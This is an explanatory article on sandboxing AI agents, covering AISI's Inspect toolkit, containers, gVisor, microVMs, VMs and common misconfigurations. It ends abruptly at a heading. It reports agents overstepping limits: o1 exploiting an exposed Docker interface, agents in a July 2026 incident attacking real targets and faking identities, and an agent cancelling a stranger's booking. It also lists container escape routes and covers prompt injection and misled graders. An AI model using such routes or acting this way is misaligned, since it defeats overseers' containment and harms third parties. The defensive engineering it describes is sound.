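# Sandboxing AI Agents: Levels of Isolation, Their Costs and Their Failures

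## What a sandbox for an AI agent is

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program can run without reaching the systems around it. Software engineers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions until a task is done. Agents add to the concern about untrusted code because the model writes its commands as it goes, so nobody has read them in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, writes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) that testers can hardly predict which tools an agent will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

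### From request to result

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it a list of tools, which are functions it may request, and connect it to ordinary software that checks its output for these requests. When the output contains a request (a tool call), the software runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

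*Sandboxing*, a manual page for AISI's testing framework Inspect, gives an example of a model using a sandbox. The model has to answer whether the current directory contains a file named "bar.txt", and its only tool lists files. It requests the tool and names a directory. The software turns the request into "ls", the standard shell command for listing files (a shell is the program that accepts typed commands), and runs it in a sandbox where the testers have placed "bar.txt". The software then passes the output, a few file names, to the model as text, and the model can answer yes. If the command had failed, the model would have received the error message and could have tried something else.

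Nothing in this circuit requires the command to be harmless. Many agents have a general shell tool instead of a file lister, and the same circuit can be used to delete files, read a stored password or send a customer database to a stranger's server. Inspect has a "local" setting that runs commands directly on the tester's machine, where a mistaken deletion removes the tester's own files instead of the disposable copy it would destroy in a sandbox.

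An intruder normally has to break into a machine before running commands on it, whereas an agent's operators give it that ability by design. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether an agent can get out of its sandbox.

### Host, kernel, container, virtual machine

The host is the machine a sandbox runs on, such as a laptop or a rented server. The kernel is the core of the host's operating system and controls files, hardware and running programs. To open a file or send data over the network, a program has to send a request to the kernel, which can block it. Much of sandboxing consists of making the kernel block more of these requests.

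A container is a group of running programs that the kernel gives a private view of files and the network. From the inside, it looks like a complete computer, and the host's own files are not visible. However, all containers on a host share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A careless setting that gives the container extra privileges can do the same. Docker is the best-known software for making containers.

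A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among the VMs and keeps them apart from the host. An agent that takes control of a VM's kernel therefore controls only the simulated machine, and would also have to defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. Engineers can also run a container inside a VM. Marchand and colleagues, who measure how well models break out of containers, do this so that a model that escapes its container is still inside the VM and not on the machine that runs the test.

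Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, such as a request for a web page or the upload of a stolen file. An agent whose container hides every file on the host can still do harm elsewhere if its egress is open, so designers treat the network separately from the host.

### Three axes and the levels made from them

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the agent from escaping the sandbox onto the host machine or damaging that machine. Network isolation controls which outside systems, including the internet, the agent can contact.

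An isolation level is a setting of these restrictions, usually named, that a team can pick for a task instead of designing a new sandbox. AISI described the principle as "matching containment to the risk of the work" when it published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to building evaluation infrastructure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has levels named "standard" and "strict" in Hawk, its platform for running evaluations. These names can be misleading, because an operator of Hawk can select "strict" and then permit every internet domain without changing the label.

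### Four ways an agent comes to do harm

The most obvious way an agent can cause damage is by accident. It may misread its task or mistype a path and overwrite something important. In 2025 AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as its primary current concern in agent testing.

Another is malicious text that the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the page that the model may follow, even if the user asked for something harmless. Marchand and colleagues cite earlier research in which such text overrode an agent's instructions and led to unsafe tool use.

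An agent can also do harm by pursuing its assigned task in a way its operator never intended. Marchand and colleagues recount a case from OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model. During a hacking exercise, the model came across a misconfigured control interface on the machine hosting the test and used it to read protected files. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same kind of explanation for agents that targeted real people and organisations over the internet in July 2026 while trying to solve a practice challenge.

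The model itself may also have hostile intent and work against its operators. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) were most concerned with this case in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They expected an advanced AI with almost any goal to seek self-preservation and resources, and so to falsify tests and leave dormant copies of itself in hardware. Evidence of this in present systems is limited, but Marchand and colleagues cite work in which models reasoned strategically about evading oversight when that served the objectives they had been trained on. In practice, an observer may struggle to tell hostility from persistence. One of the agents in the July 2026 incident invented fake identities to win approval for malicious code, which looks hostile, but AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at the assigned task. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood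 that it was acting on the real world.

A sandbox helps in all of these cases because it restricts what a command can do, whatever produced the command. If the kernel blocks access to a file, the agent can't open it, whether the request came from a mistake or from malice. Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, that even a perfectly aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if the system around it allows it, and that an attacker who has hijacked a model gains nothing if the system blocks the action.

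A sandbox protects better against a clumsy agent, which will often just fail when it meets a barrier, than against a hostile or very persistent one, which may look for a gap. Babcock and colleagues searched public records of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. The barrier also does not protect anything the operators have put inside it.

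A sandbox leaves the causes of an agent's harmful actions in place. A model that tried to delete the wrong directory may well try again on the next run, and the poisoned web page is still online. Babcock and colleagues valued containment as a way to test a system while researchers work on making the system itself safe, not as a long-term solution. They argued that disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough even for testing, because an AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware.

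### Escapes and out-of-scope actions

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program, and runs the agent in a container that has no access to the host's files. The agent finds a flaw in the container software, uses it to reach the host and reads the payroll folder. This is an escape, because the agent has crossed a technical boundary that was meant to contain it.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find a free hour for a meeting and gives it an account that can edit everyone's calendar. The agent cancels a colleague's medical appointment to make room. The account allowed the change, so no barrier failed. This is an out-of-scope action, which means the agent used access the operator had granted to do something beyond its authorised task.

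Testers can measure escapes fairly objectively. Marchand and colleagues place a file outside the container and check whether the model retrieves its contents. Out-of-scope actions are harder to count because somebody has to judge what the operator meant to authorise. Rashidi reports that one group of researchers found benign but out-of-scope actions at rates up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. That figure is the top of a range from a single study, so it is a poor guide to agents in general. Rashidi also found that none of the access control papers in his collection dealt with such actions.

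A real case resembles the calendar example. In a post on sandboxing, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, describes an agent that was booking a gym class for its user and cancelled a stranger's reservation through a booking system it was authorized to use. According to CoSAI, no isolation boundary would have stopped the agent. Its permissions specified which functions it could call but not whose bookings it could change. Narrower permissions in the booking system would have helped.

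People in the field use these words differently. CoSAI lists the July 2026 incident at AISI under "containment failures" because the agent reached systems it should not have been able to reach. AISI insists that no agent escaped, because its testers had deliberately switched on internet access. If an escape means crossing a boundary that was meant to hold, AISI is right. But the disagreement matters little in practice, because one of the remedies AISI announced is tighter control of internet access, which is a form of containment.

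### Evaluation and deployment

Two groups put agents in sandboxes, and they need different things from them. Evaluators want to find out the most that a model can do, so they remove whatever might hold it back, a practice known as elicitation. AISI, as a trusted testing partner of the developers, can have a model's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking requests) switched off, and in the tests behind the July 2026 incident it had also allowed open internet access. It stresses that the public does not get models in this condition. In some evaluations, AISI also asks the agent to break out of the sandbox. With the classifiers off, the sandbox has to contain attacks that they would otherwise help block.

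An evaluator's sandbox doesn't need to contain much of value, since its files are usually created just for the test. Inspect creates a separate sandbox for each test item so that one attempt can't affect another, and by default it removes the sandboxes when the task is finished.

A company that deploys an agent has the opposite problem. It can leave the filters on, but the agent is useful only if it can touch real things: the firm's source code, a customer's inbox, an account that spends money. An empty sandbox with no connections would be very safe and would get no work done. Even a modest coding assistant raises the issue, because, as the University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* explains to the university's own developers, such a tool runs commands as well as suggesting text. (Cambridge presents its sandboxes as a trial, and has not settled on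 them.)

Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe the task as capping the "blast radius", the damage an agent could do if it went wrong. They accept that some risk will always remain, and argue that limiting the damage can justify deploying a very capable agent. They also report that the company judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release in April 2026.

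### Early history

Babcock and colleagues wrote their guidelines in 2017, before language-model agents were in use, and sorted containment by how much inconvenience researchers would tolerate. Heavy containment included measures such as restricting an AI's output to a few yes-or-no answers or running it as an encrypted computation. Medium containment added modest inconvenience, such as constant outside supervision. Light containment covered whatever was simple enough for people to adopt willingly, including VMs, firewalls and software sandboxes. They thought light measures were unlikely to hold a superintelligent system, and the containers and VMs around today's agents are light by their scale. They also advised developers to layer existing tools so that a single flaw would not defeat all the protections. AISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect as open-source software on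 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented it as a way to score models on knowledge, reasoning and autonomous capabilities, and did not mention sandboxes. AISI dates its sandboxing toolkit to 7 August 2025. The toolkit has three plug-ins, for Docker containers, for large groups of containers managed by Kubernetes, and for VMs on the Proxmox platform, along with a written protocol for choosing among them. By then AISI had used every part of the toolkit internally and had helped METR, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the plug-ins for their own tests.

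## How Inspect runs an agent's tool calls

Inspect keeps the model and the evaluation program outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The evaluation program, written in Python, sends the model questions, carries out its tool calls and grades its answers. The model itself often runs on the servers of the company that sells access to it. Only the work that a tool passes to the sandbox, such as listing files or running a script, happens there.

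AISI gives security as one reason for this design, since every command comes from outside the sandbox and Inspect has to start it. However, a script that the agent launches can start further programs that don't individually pass through Inspect. The evaluation program also holds things that an agent should not touch, including the model's access keys, the correct answers and the test log. Keeping the program outside the sandbox puts a barrier between them and the agent's commands. The design is also flexible, because testers can replace the sandbox and keep the rest of the test. AISI had found existing products too narrow, since some could run Python code securely but cut the agent off from the internet or from files.

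### One tool call, machine by machine

In the earlier example, a model has to find out whether a directory contains "bar.txt". If the tester runs this test on a laptop with Docker as the sandbox, Inspect runs on the laptop, starts a container and copies "bar.txt" into it. Inspect then sends the question and a description of the file-listing tool to the model provider's servers. The model runs on those servers and produces text that includes a request to list a directory, but Inspect has not yet carried out the request.

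When the text comes back to the laptop, Inspect recognises the request and runs the tool, a short Python function named list_files. The function runs on the laptop, in the same process as the rest of the evaluation program. AISI stresses that creating a sandbox does not move tools into it. The function reaches the container with one line of code, sandbox().exec(). The sandbox() call finds the container that belongs to the current test item, and exec() runs "ls" there on the directory the model named.

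Only the "ls" command runs in the container. Its output returns to the function on the laptop, and Inspect sends it to the provider's servers, where the model writes its answer. A scorer, a function that marks answers, then runs on the laptop and checks whether the answer contains "Yes".

### Commands, files and users

The list_files function relies on a small interface that every type of sandbox has to provide, and it contains no reference to Docker. The interface's main operations are exec(), which runs a command; read_file(), which copies a file's contents out; and write_file(), which puts a file in. A tester can therefore use the same tool with a container on a laptop or a VM in a data centre.

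Inspect is designed to distinguish the agent's failures from the infrastructure's. It returns expected errors, such as a missing file or denied permission, to the model. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to a remote container, ends the test item and is not reported to the model.

Timeouts are harder to classify. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, the manual page for people who write new sandbox types, defines one code for a command that ran past its deadline and another for a sandbox that didn't respond. A coding benchmark can fairly mark a program wrong for running too long, but it shouldn't penalise the model because Docker stalled. Some sandbox types can't distinguish the two cases. A sandbox may also retry a command up to twice after a timeout, so testers need to turn off retries for any command that would change the result if run again.

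Each of these operations runs as a particular user. The kernel checks which user a program is running as before letting it open a file, and root, the most powerful user, can open nearly any file. A tool can specify the user for an operation. Otherwise, the operation runs as the sandbox's default user, which may be root.

A tester may restrict the agent's shell commands to a limited account but also provide a separate tool that fetches any file the agent asks for. If that tool runs as root, the agent can use it to read files that its own account can't open, perhaps including the solution to the challenge. AISI advises tool authors to pass the agent's user whenever they read or write files on its behalf, because Inspect does not infer it. Older sandbox types may not support a named user for file operations, in which case Inspect rejects the call.

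### Limits and fresh sandboxes

By default, Inspect limits a command's output to 10 MB and a file read to 100 MB. These limits stop a runaway command from exhausting memory or hanging the evaluation, and AISI writes that reaching one usually indicates an error by the model. A file read above the limit produces an error, but when a command's output exceeds its limit, the built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and report success. A scorer that reads a long list of results could then mark the test on an incomplete list without anyone noticing. AISI recommends writing large output to a file and reading the file. Testers can also raise both limits.

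In Inspect, a sample is a single test item. Each sample gets its own sandbox. To save time, Inspect does slow preparation, such as building the template for a container, once for all samples with the same configuration. It then starts each sample's sandbox, copies in the files and runs a setup script if the tester supplied one. The sandbox lasts for the whole sample, so files that the agent writes in one tool call are still there for later calls.

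One sample can also have several sandboxes. In a hacking test, the agent might work in one container and attack another that the tester has named "victim". Testers who want to examine what an agent left behind can tell Inspect to keep the sandboxes, and then have to remove them by hand.

### Types of sandbox

AISI's manual lists eight types. Docker and "local" come with Inspect, and the others are separate packages.

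| Type | Where the agent's commands run | When testers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | On the machine running the evaluation, with no isolation | Only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox |
| Docker | In containers on the tester's machine | To get started, and for tests with several containers |
| Kubernetes | In containers on a cluster of machines | For complex environments and for numbers of containers that rise and fall with demand |
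| Proxmox | In VMs on a Proxmox server | For high-risk evaluations |
| Vagrant | In VMs on any hypervisor that the Vagrant software supports | For VMs on a hypervisor other than Proxmox |
| Daytona | In a sandbox on Daytona's cloud | For many samples at once without a cluster of one's own, including samples with several linked containers |
| Modal | In a container on Modal's cloud | For many samples at once, with one container each |
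| OpenShell | In an NVIDIA OpenShell sandbox, with rules for files and the network | For tests that need such rules |

The "local" sandbox type isolates nothing. It offers the same interface as the other types, so a test can appear to have a sandbox when it has none. Even if another sandbox surrounds the whole evaluation, the agent's commands share a file system with the program testing the agent.

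Daytona and Modal separate an agent from the tester's files more than Docker on a laptop does, because the agent's commands run on a different computer. The Inspect process stays on the tester's machine while each sample runs in the cloud, according to *Inspect Sandboxes*, a guide from Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with AISI.

The sandbox types have different maintainers, so testers depend on the maintainer of the type they choose to fix its faults. According to UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions*, a directory of add-ons, AISI maintains the packages for Kubernetes, Proxmox and VMs rented from Amazon. Meridian Labs maintains those for Daytona and Modal, and an individual developer publishes the Vagrant package.

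Docker's configuration files also work with Kubernetes, Daytona, Modal and OpenShell sandboxes, but not with Proxmox or Vagrant, so a team that moves from containers to those VMs has to rewrite the configuration for its test environment.

### Restricting the tools

At the strictest setting of tooling isolation, the model has no tools and can only write text. A narrow function such as the file lister runs only "ls", on a directory the model chooses. This lets the model list files in the container, but it can't write or run a program.

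A shell removes most of this control. An agent with a shell can list, edit and delete files by typing commands, so withholding Inspect's separate text editor would achieve little. Another Inspect tool gives the model a desktop, which it sees through screenshots and controls by mouse and keyboard. According to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, the shell, text editor and desktop tools all require a sandbox.

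Narrow tools are safer, but they can spoil a test, because a model that can only list files can't show how well it hacks. In the hacking example in UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, the agent can use a shell and run Python, so the Docker container has to provide the protection.

Testers who need to give an agent a shell can still use Inspect's approvers, which check a tool call before it runs and can approve, change or reject it. According to UK AISI's *Extensions*, a tester can send every call to a person, send only selected calls, or let a program decide and pass doubtful cases on. Reviewing every call would be slow in a long test. Policy Sandbox, an add-on by another developer, instead applies rules to commands and file operations.

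Another option is to run the agent's shell as an unprivileged user, meaning one without root's powers. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool* shows that Inspect's text editor, for example, accepts a user name for this purpose. The agent can then work on its own files, but the kernel blocks its access to others in the same container, such as a scoring script. The "strict" level in METR's *Isolation Levels* also runs the sandbox without privileges.

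### Work that happens outside the sandbox

A sandbox restricts only the code that runs inside it, and Inspect runs a good deal of code outside it. Suppose a tester cuts a container off from the network and gives the model a custom tool for downloading web pages. If the tool downloads pages with ordinary Python instead of through exec(), the request comes from the tester's machine, and the container's network setting doesn't affect it. The model chooses the address, so it can reach the internet during a test that seems to be offline.

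Scorers carry the same risk. To mark a programming task, a scorer may need to run code that the agent wrote. If it runs this untrusted code directly, the code runs on the tester's machine, even though the sandbox contained the agent throughout the test. For this reason, AISI lists scorers, along with tools and agents, as code that may need a sandbox.

Two of Inspect's own tools bypass the sandbox by design. Web search goes through a search provider, so an agent in a container without network access can still search and can put any text in the query. The code execution tool runs code in a Python environment hosted by the model's provider, where the provider's restrictions apply instead of those the tester set for the container. The simplest way to prevent an agent from bypassing the sandbox through these tools is to withhold them.

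Inspect also has "sandbox services", which work in the opposite direction by letting code inside the sandbox call chosen functions in the main Inspect process. Inspect uses one when a human takes a test in place of a model, so that the person can start, stop and submit the task from within the sandbox. The requests pass through a folder that only one user, or root, can open. UK AISI cautions that this is not a security boundary between users of the sandbox. An agent that became root could call the service too. This is harmless if the service only adds and subtracts numbers, as in the documentation's example, but a more powerful function would let the agent do more outside the sandbox.

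### Attacks through returned output

A tester who closes all these routes must still let output back into the evaluation program, and the agent can control much of that output. The program normally stores the output as data and passes it to the model, but a flaw in Inspect or a carelessly written tool could cause the program to execute part of it as code. In 2025 AISI wrote that sandboxed agents might in future use injection attacks to try to access Inspect's Python code. AISI was considering mitigations at the time and did not describe any case of this happening.

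Such an attack would be serious because the agent's code would run on the tester's machine without having to break out of the container. There it might use the network, change scores or read keys. UK AISI describes how testers can keep the real key out of Inspect by routing model requests through an intermediate server that adds it. An attacker who controlled Inspect might still send requests through that server, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

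Returned text can also mislead a grader even when the Python code has no flaws. Some scorers use a language model to judge answers, and by default Inspect uses the model under test. An agent could in principle include text in its answer that causes the grader to pass it. A tester can choose a different model so that the model under test does not grade its own work, but the new grader still reads the same text and could also be misled.

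### What AISI assumes about adversarial models

When AISI described the toolkit in 2025, it treated defences against models that attack their sandboxes as research in progress. In its current, more cautious manual, AISI tells testers not to rely on an unprivileged user to contain an adversarial model, since "a capable model may get root in its container". Running as an unprivileged user still helps against mistakes and weaker agents, but a test of a strong model needs a barrier that holds even when the agent controls everything inside the container.

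According to the manual, Inspect blocks containers from writing to the host's folders by default, partly because a malicious agent could rewrite the configuration file to gain more privileges in later tests.

Inspect refuses to run with a version of Docker that lacks the features it needs, but it does not check whether the operator has installed security updates for Docker or the host. An evaluation that starts normally may therefore be running on software with known vulnerabilities that an agent might exploit.

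### Adoption and the Engineering Playbook

Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then gave up its own evaluation framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It told AISI that Inspect had features it would have needed months to build, including secure agent sandboxes. METR built its Hawk platform on Inspect and contributes to Inspect's code. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the main Inspect project. All of this comes from AISI's account of its own product. It shows that experienced evaluators find the toolkit useful, but it isn't evidence that the sandboxes withstand attack.

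Organisations that adopt Inspect still need other infrastructure. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published on 18 June 2026, divides the infrastructure AISI built for itself into five layers. Evaluate covers the testing framework, and Isolate covers the sandboxes. Connect sits between researchers and model providers, where an organisation can audit calls to models and control their cost. Run is the platform where researchers work, including its data and computing power. Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on supercomputers. Connect is directly relevant to Inspect's design because calls to the model leave from the evaluation program, where restrictions on the sandbox don't apply.

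## Separating the agent from the host machine

An agent that becomes root in its sandbox controls everything there, and how far it can go next depends on what connects the sandbox to the host. Suppose the agent runs a program that opens a file named "notes.txt". To open the file, the program makes a system call, which is a request to a kernel. The host's own kernel answers this call in weaker sandbox designs, while something else answers it in stronger ones.

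The designs also differ in attack surface, the amount of code an attacker can send requests to. A smaller attack surface is safer because any of that code may contain a mistake. The Linux kernel, which most of these sandboxes use, has more than three hundred system calls and a very large attack surface.

### An ordinary process with restrictions

The lightest design runs the agent's commands as ordinary programs on the host and relies on the operating system to limit them. Without extra rules, a program can read any file that the user running it can read. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account can therefore open whatever the developer can, including saved passwords and keys.

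Landlock, a feature of Linux, lets a program give up access to every folder outside a chosen set. The restriction also applies to any program it starts, and none of them can lift it. The kernel refuses to open a file if either the ordinary permissions or the Landlock rules forbid it. OpenShell, the NVIDIA sandbox that Inspect supports, uses Landlock for its file rules. NVIDIA points out in its security advice that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design. This is a good reason to enforce the rules in the operating system, because a filter that checks the text of a command may miss what a script will do once it runs, whereas the kernel receives the actual request.

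The agent's programs still share the kernel with the host, along with any files and services that the rules let them use. A bug in the kernel could let an agent escape, but a gap in the rules would be easier to exploit. If the rules allowed the agent to change a script that the host runs at startup, the host would later run the agent's code without restrictions.

### How the kernel makes a container

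Docker creates a container by combining several Linux kernel features, since Linux has no single container feature. Four of these features provide most of the isolation.

Namespaces give a group of programs its own version of something the whole machine would otherwise share. One namespace provides a separate file tree, and another provides separate network connections. A third provides a separate list of running programs, so the agent cannot see or stop the host's programs. Linux can also translate user accounts, so that root inside the container is an ordinary user outside it. Docker leaves this translation off by default, so root in a container is also root to the host's kernel, limited only by the container's other restrictions.

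Control groups limit a container's use of resources such as processor time and memory. One of AISI's example configurations gives a container one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. These limits prevent a runaway program from starving the host or the other tests on it, but they don't hide anything from the agent. The Cyber Scheme's *Virtualisation and Containerisation*, a syllabus for security testers, lists missing quotas among the common weaknesses of containers.

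Capabilities divide root's power into about forty separate privileges. One lets a program load code into the kernel, and another lets it set the system clock. Docker withholds most of them from a container's root user by default. Operators can remove more, and Anthropic recommends dropping capabilities in its guidance on deploying agents securely.

A system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, makes the kernel check each system call against a list before acting on it. Docker's default filter blocks a few dozen calls that ordinary programs rarely need. Seccomp can detect an attempt to open a file but can't read the file's name, so it can't allow "notes.txt" and block a password file.

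When the agent's program opens "notes.txt" in a container, the call goes directly to the host's kernel. The filter allows it, since almost every program opens files. The kernel then looks up the name in the container's own file tree, so a request for the system's list of users finds the container's copy, not the host's. It then checks the user's permissions and opens the file.

### Why a shared kernel is the weak point

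All four features are parts of the same kernel that carries out the agent's calls, so one flaw in that kernel can defeat them all. For example, if a bug in the code that manages memory lets a program run its own instructions with the kernel's authority, that program can leave its namespaces, restore its capabilities and read any file on the host. The filter reduces this risk because an agent can't exploit a bug in a call that the filter blocks, but it has to allow hundreds of calls for normal software to work.

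Marchand and colleagues built their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, from documented kinds of flaws. Some are in the kernel, including timing errors in how it copies memory and faults in eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Others are in the software around the kernel. Docker starts containers with a program called runc, which has the host's privileges while it sets up the restrictions, so a mistake during setup can expose the host even if the kernel is sound. A third group is in orchestration software, which manages containers across many machines. An agent may find a stored secret there or reach the controls of the whole cluster.

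A survey that Marchand and colleagues cite counted more than 200 documented vulnerabilities in container systems. The count shows how many different components have to be free of mistakes, but not how many flaws remain on a well-maintained host, because vendors fix them once they learn of them. According to Marchand and colleagues, companies that run AI models on a very large scale typically use gVisor or microVMs instead of ordinary containers. Much of the open-source software for agents still uses standard Docker because it is fast and compatible with existing programs.

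### A user-space kernel

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, places another program between the container and the host's kernel. This program imitates a Linux kernel but runs in user space, the part of the system where ordinary programs run without the kernel's authority. When the agent's program opens "notes.txt", gVisor intercepts the call and handles it with its own code for files and permissions. If it needs the contents from the host's disk, it asks the host's kernel for them, using the small set of calls that its own filter permits.

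The agent still shares the host's kernel but no longer chooses what to send it. If gVisor answers an unusual Linux call itself, the agent can't reach a bug in the host kernel's version of that call. To escape, an agent would normally have to find a flaw in gVisor's imitation of the kernel, take control of the gVisor process, and then find a second flaw in the host's kernel that the few remaining calls can trigger. Google also wrote gVisor in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels written in C.

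Using a graphics processor (GPU) in the sandbox weakens this arrangement. According to Adam the Automator, a tutorial site, the component that lets a gVisor container use an NVIDIA GPU still exposes some paths into the kernel and works only with certain driver versions. Most agents are unaffected, because the model runs elsewhere and the sandbox only runs shell commands, but an agent that trains its own models as part of a test may well need a GPU.

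### MicroVMs

Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, starts a small VM with a real Linux kernel inside, usually called the guest kernel. The agent's program sends its call to the guest kernel, which looks up "notes.txt" and checks the permissions. If the contents are not already in memory, the guest kernel requests a numbered block of data from its virtual disk. Firecracker, an ordinary process on the host, reads that block from the large file that stands in for the disk, so the host's kernel never handles a request for "notes.txt".

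The processor enforces the separation. It runs the guest kernel in a special mode, and if the guest tries to access memory or hardware it hasn't been given, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor. Firecracker uses KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux, so the host's kernel is still involved. However, the guest can reach only the part of that kernel that runs VMs and the few virtual devices that Firecracker provides, such as a disk and a network card.

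An agent that had taken over the guest kernel would still have to exploit a flaw in KVM, a virtual device or the processor to reach the host. The University of Cambridge, whose trial of Docker Sandboxes uses microVMs, calls this "a materially stronger boundary" than a container's. In case an attacker compromises a virtual device, Firecracker's developers provide a companion program that confines the Firecracker process with namespaces and a system-call filter. An attacker who took over that process would still be confined to something like a container.

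Kata Containers is open-source software that runs each container in its own lightweight VM but lets operators manage it like any other container. In Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts the project, the engineer Janet Kuo argues that agents need this kind of strict sandboxing if they run generated code, use a shell or interact with the network. She accepts standard containers for agents that only summarise text or do calculations. Adam the Automator similarly considers standard containers sufficient when agents execute only code that the operator controls. An agent with a general shell tool is in the riskier category under both criteria.

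### Full virtual machines

A full VM opens "notes.txt" the same way a microVM does, through its own kernel and a virtual disk, but it simulates more of a computer's hardware. It may have a display, USB ports and several kinds of disk controller, and it can run Windows as well as Linux. Testers need a full VM when, for example, the task involves a desktop computer or a network of machines with different operating systems.

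A full VM's extra devices give an agent more code to attack. In 2015 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike disclosed a flaw in the simulated floppy-disk drive of QEMU, a widely used program for running VMs. Hardly anyone needed a floppy drive by then, but the code was still present, and an attacker could use the flaw to escape the VM. Features such as shared folders and a shared clipboard add further openings. A full VM is therefore not always safer than a microVM, even though it is heavier. An operator who chooses a full VM for security should remove the devices that the task doesn't need.

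A Type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, while a Type 2 hypervisor runs as a program on an existing operating system. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions judged in the first version of its hypervisor requirements that Type 1 gives more assurance, because there is no host operating system to attack. KVM doesn't fit neatly into either type because it turns Linux itself into the hypervisor.

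The designers of Windows trust this boundary enough to protect passwords and encryption keys with it. Course notes from Rutgers University describe a feature in which a hypervisor beneath Windows sets aside memory that Windows can't read, so the secrets stored there stay secret even if an attacker controls the operating system. A VM around an agent uses the same boundary for the opposite purpose, to keep something dangerous in.

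VMs on one machine share its processor and memory hardware, so cooperating programs in two VMs can sometimes signal to each other through effects such as changes in timing, without breaking the hypervisor.

### A separate physical machine

The strongest design gives the agent its own computer. When the agent opens "notes.txt", that computer's kernel opens the file on its own disk, without involving the machine that the operators want to protect. A kernel bug or hypervisor flaw on the agent's computer doesn't give the agent direct access to another machine.

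The two machines may still share a network, a storage system or an administrator's password. An agent could attack a network service on the other machine or log in with the shared password. A physical computer is also harder to reset between tests than a VM. An operator can delete a VM and start a clean one, but wiping a physical computer takes longer and may miss its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. A change to the firmware can survive a fresh installation of the operating system and affect the next test.

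### How much separation official advice calls for

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, issued interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice treats compute isolation as a scale, from running the agent alongside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. The NCSC wants agents to always operate in a sandbox, but warns that they might discover weaknesses in the configuration or the controls. It therefore encourages organisations to use several layers of isolation and check their configurations regularly.

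Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises separating the agent's execution, where possible, from its supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model. Inspect already works this way, since only the agent's commands enter the sandbox. The NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, writes that containers are "generally considered to be a weaker form of isolation" than VMs, because an operating system's kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor. MITRE wrote this for designers of embedded devices, but the reasoning does not depend on the device. NVIDIA similarly advises agent developers to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's with a microVM, a Kata container or a full VM.

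This preference for hypervisors is based on how the systems are built and on their record against human attackers. Marchand and colleagues deliberately excluded hypervisor escapes from their tests, so their results show how agents fare against containers but not how much longer a VM would hold. Babcock and colleagues had found critical flaws in VM products too. A container can be reasonable for a weak agent doing harmless work, but a hypervisor is the more defensible starting point for an agent that might attack its surroundings.

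### Configuration errors that undo isolation

An operator can choose a sound design and then remove its protection with one setting. An agent can then escape without exploiting a software flaw, because Docker is running as configured. The easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench reproduce such misconfigurations, and the leading models solved them without difficulty.

Privileged mode removes most of a container's isolation. It restores root's capabilities, gives the container access to the host's devices and switches off the system-call filter. Operators turn it on because some programs, including Docker itself, don't run properly in an ordinary container. The container keeps its separate file tree, so it may look just as isolated from the inside, but an agent with root's full powers and access to the host's disk is no longer effectively confined.

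Access to the container manager is just as serious and easier to overlook. Docker creates containers through a background service, the Docker daemon, which usually runs as root on the host and receives requests through a connection point called a socket. Developers sometimes make that socket available inside a container so that a tool there can build other containers. An agent that can use the socket can reach the host's files without breaking out of its container, by having the daemon create a second container with access to them. The misconfigured control interface that OpenAI's o1 model found in 2024 was an exposed Docker interface of this sort.

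Cambridge's sandboxes avoid the problem by running a separate Docker daemon inside each microVM. The agent can build and run containers there, but that daemon cannot control the host's containers or files.

Writable host folders cause damage more indirectly. An operator may share a folder so that the agent can work on a project or save its results there. The agent can then change any file in the folder, and the host may later run or trust one of those files. Containers and VMs both have this weakness when they share a writable folder with the host. Cambridge's microVMs have it because they receive the developer's project folder so that the agent can edit the code. Cambridge tells developers to review the agent's changes before merging them.

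Some errors expose sensitive data to the agent without giving it a route to the host. The Cyber Scheme's syllabus lists weak file permissions and sensitive information left in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. If an operator passes a password to a container this way, the agent can read it even if every barrier works. NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets in a way that keeps them from the agent, and managing each sandbox's lifecycle so that code and secrets don't build up inside.

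### How Inspect handles shared folders

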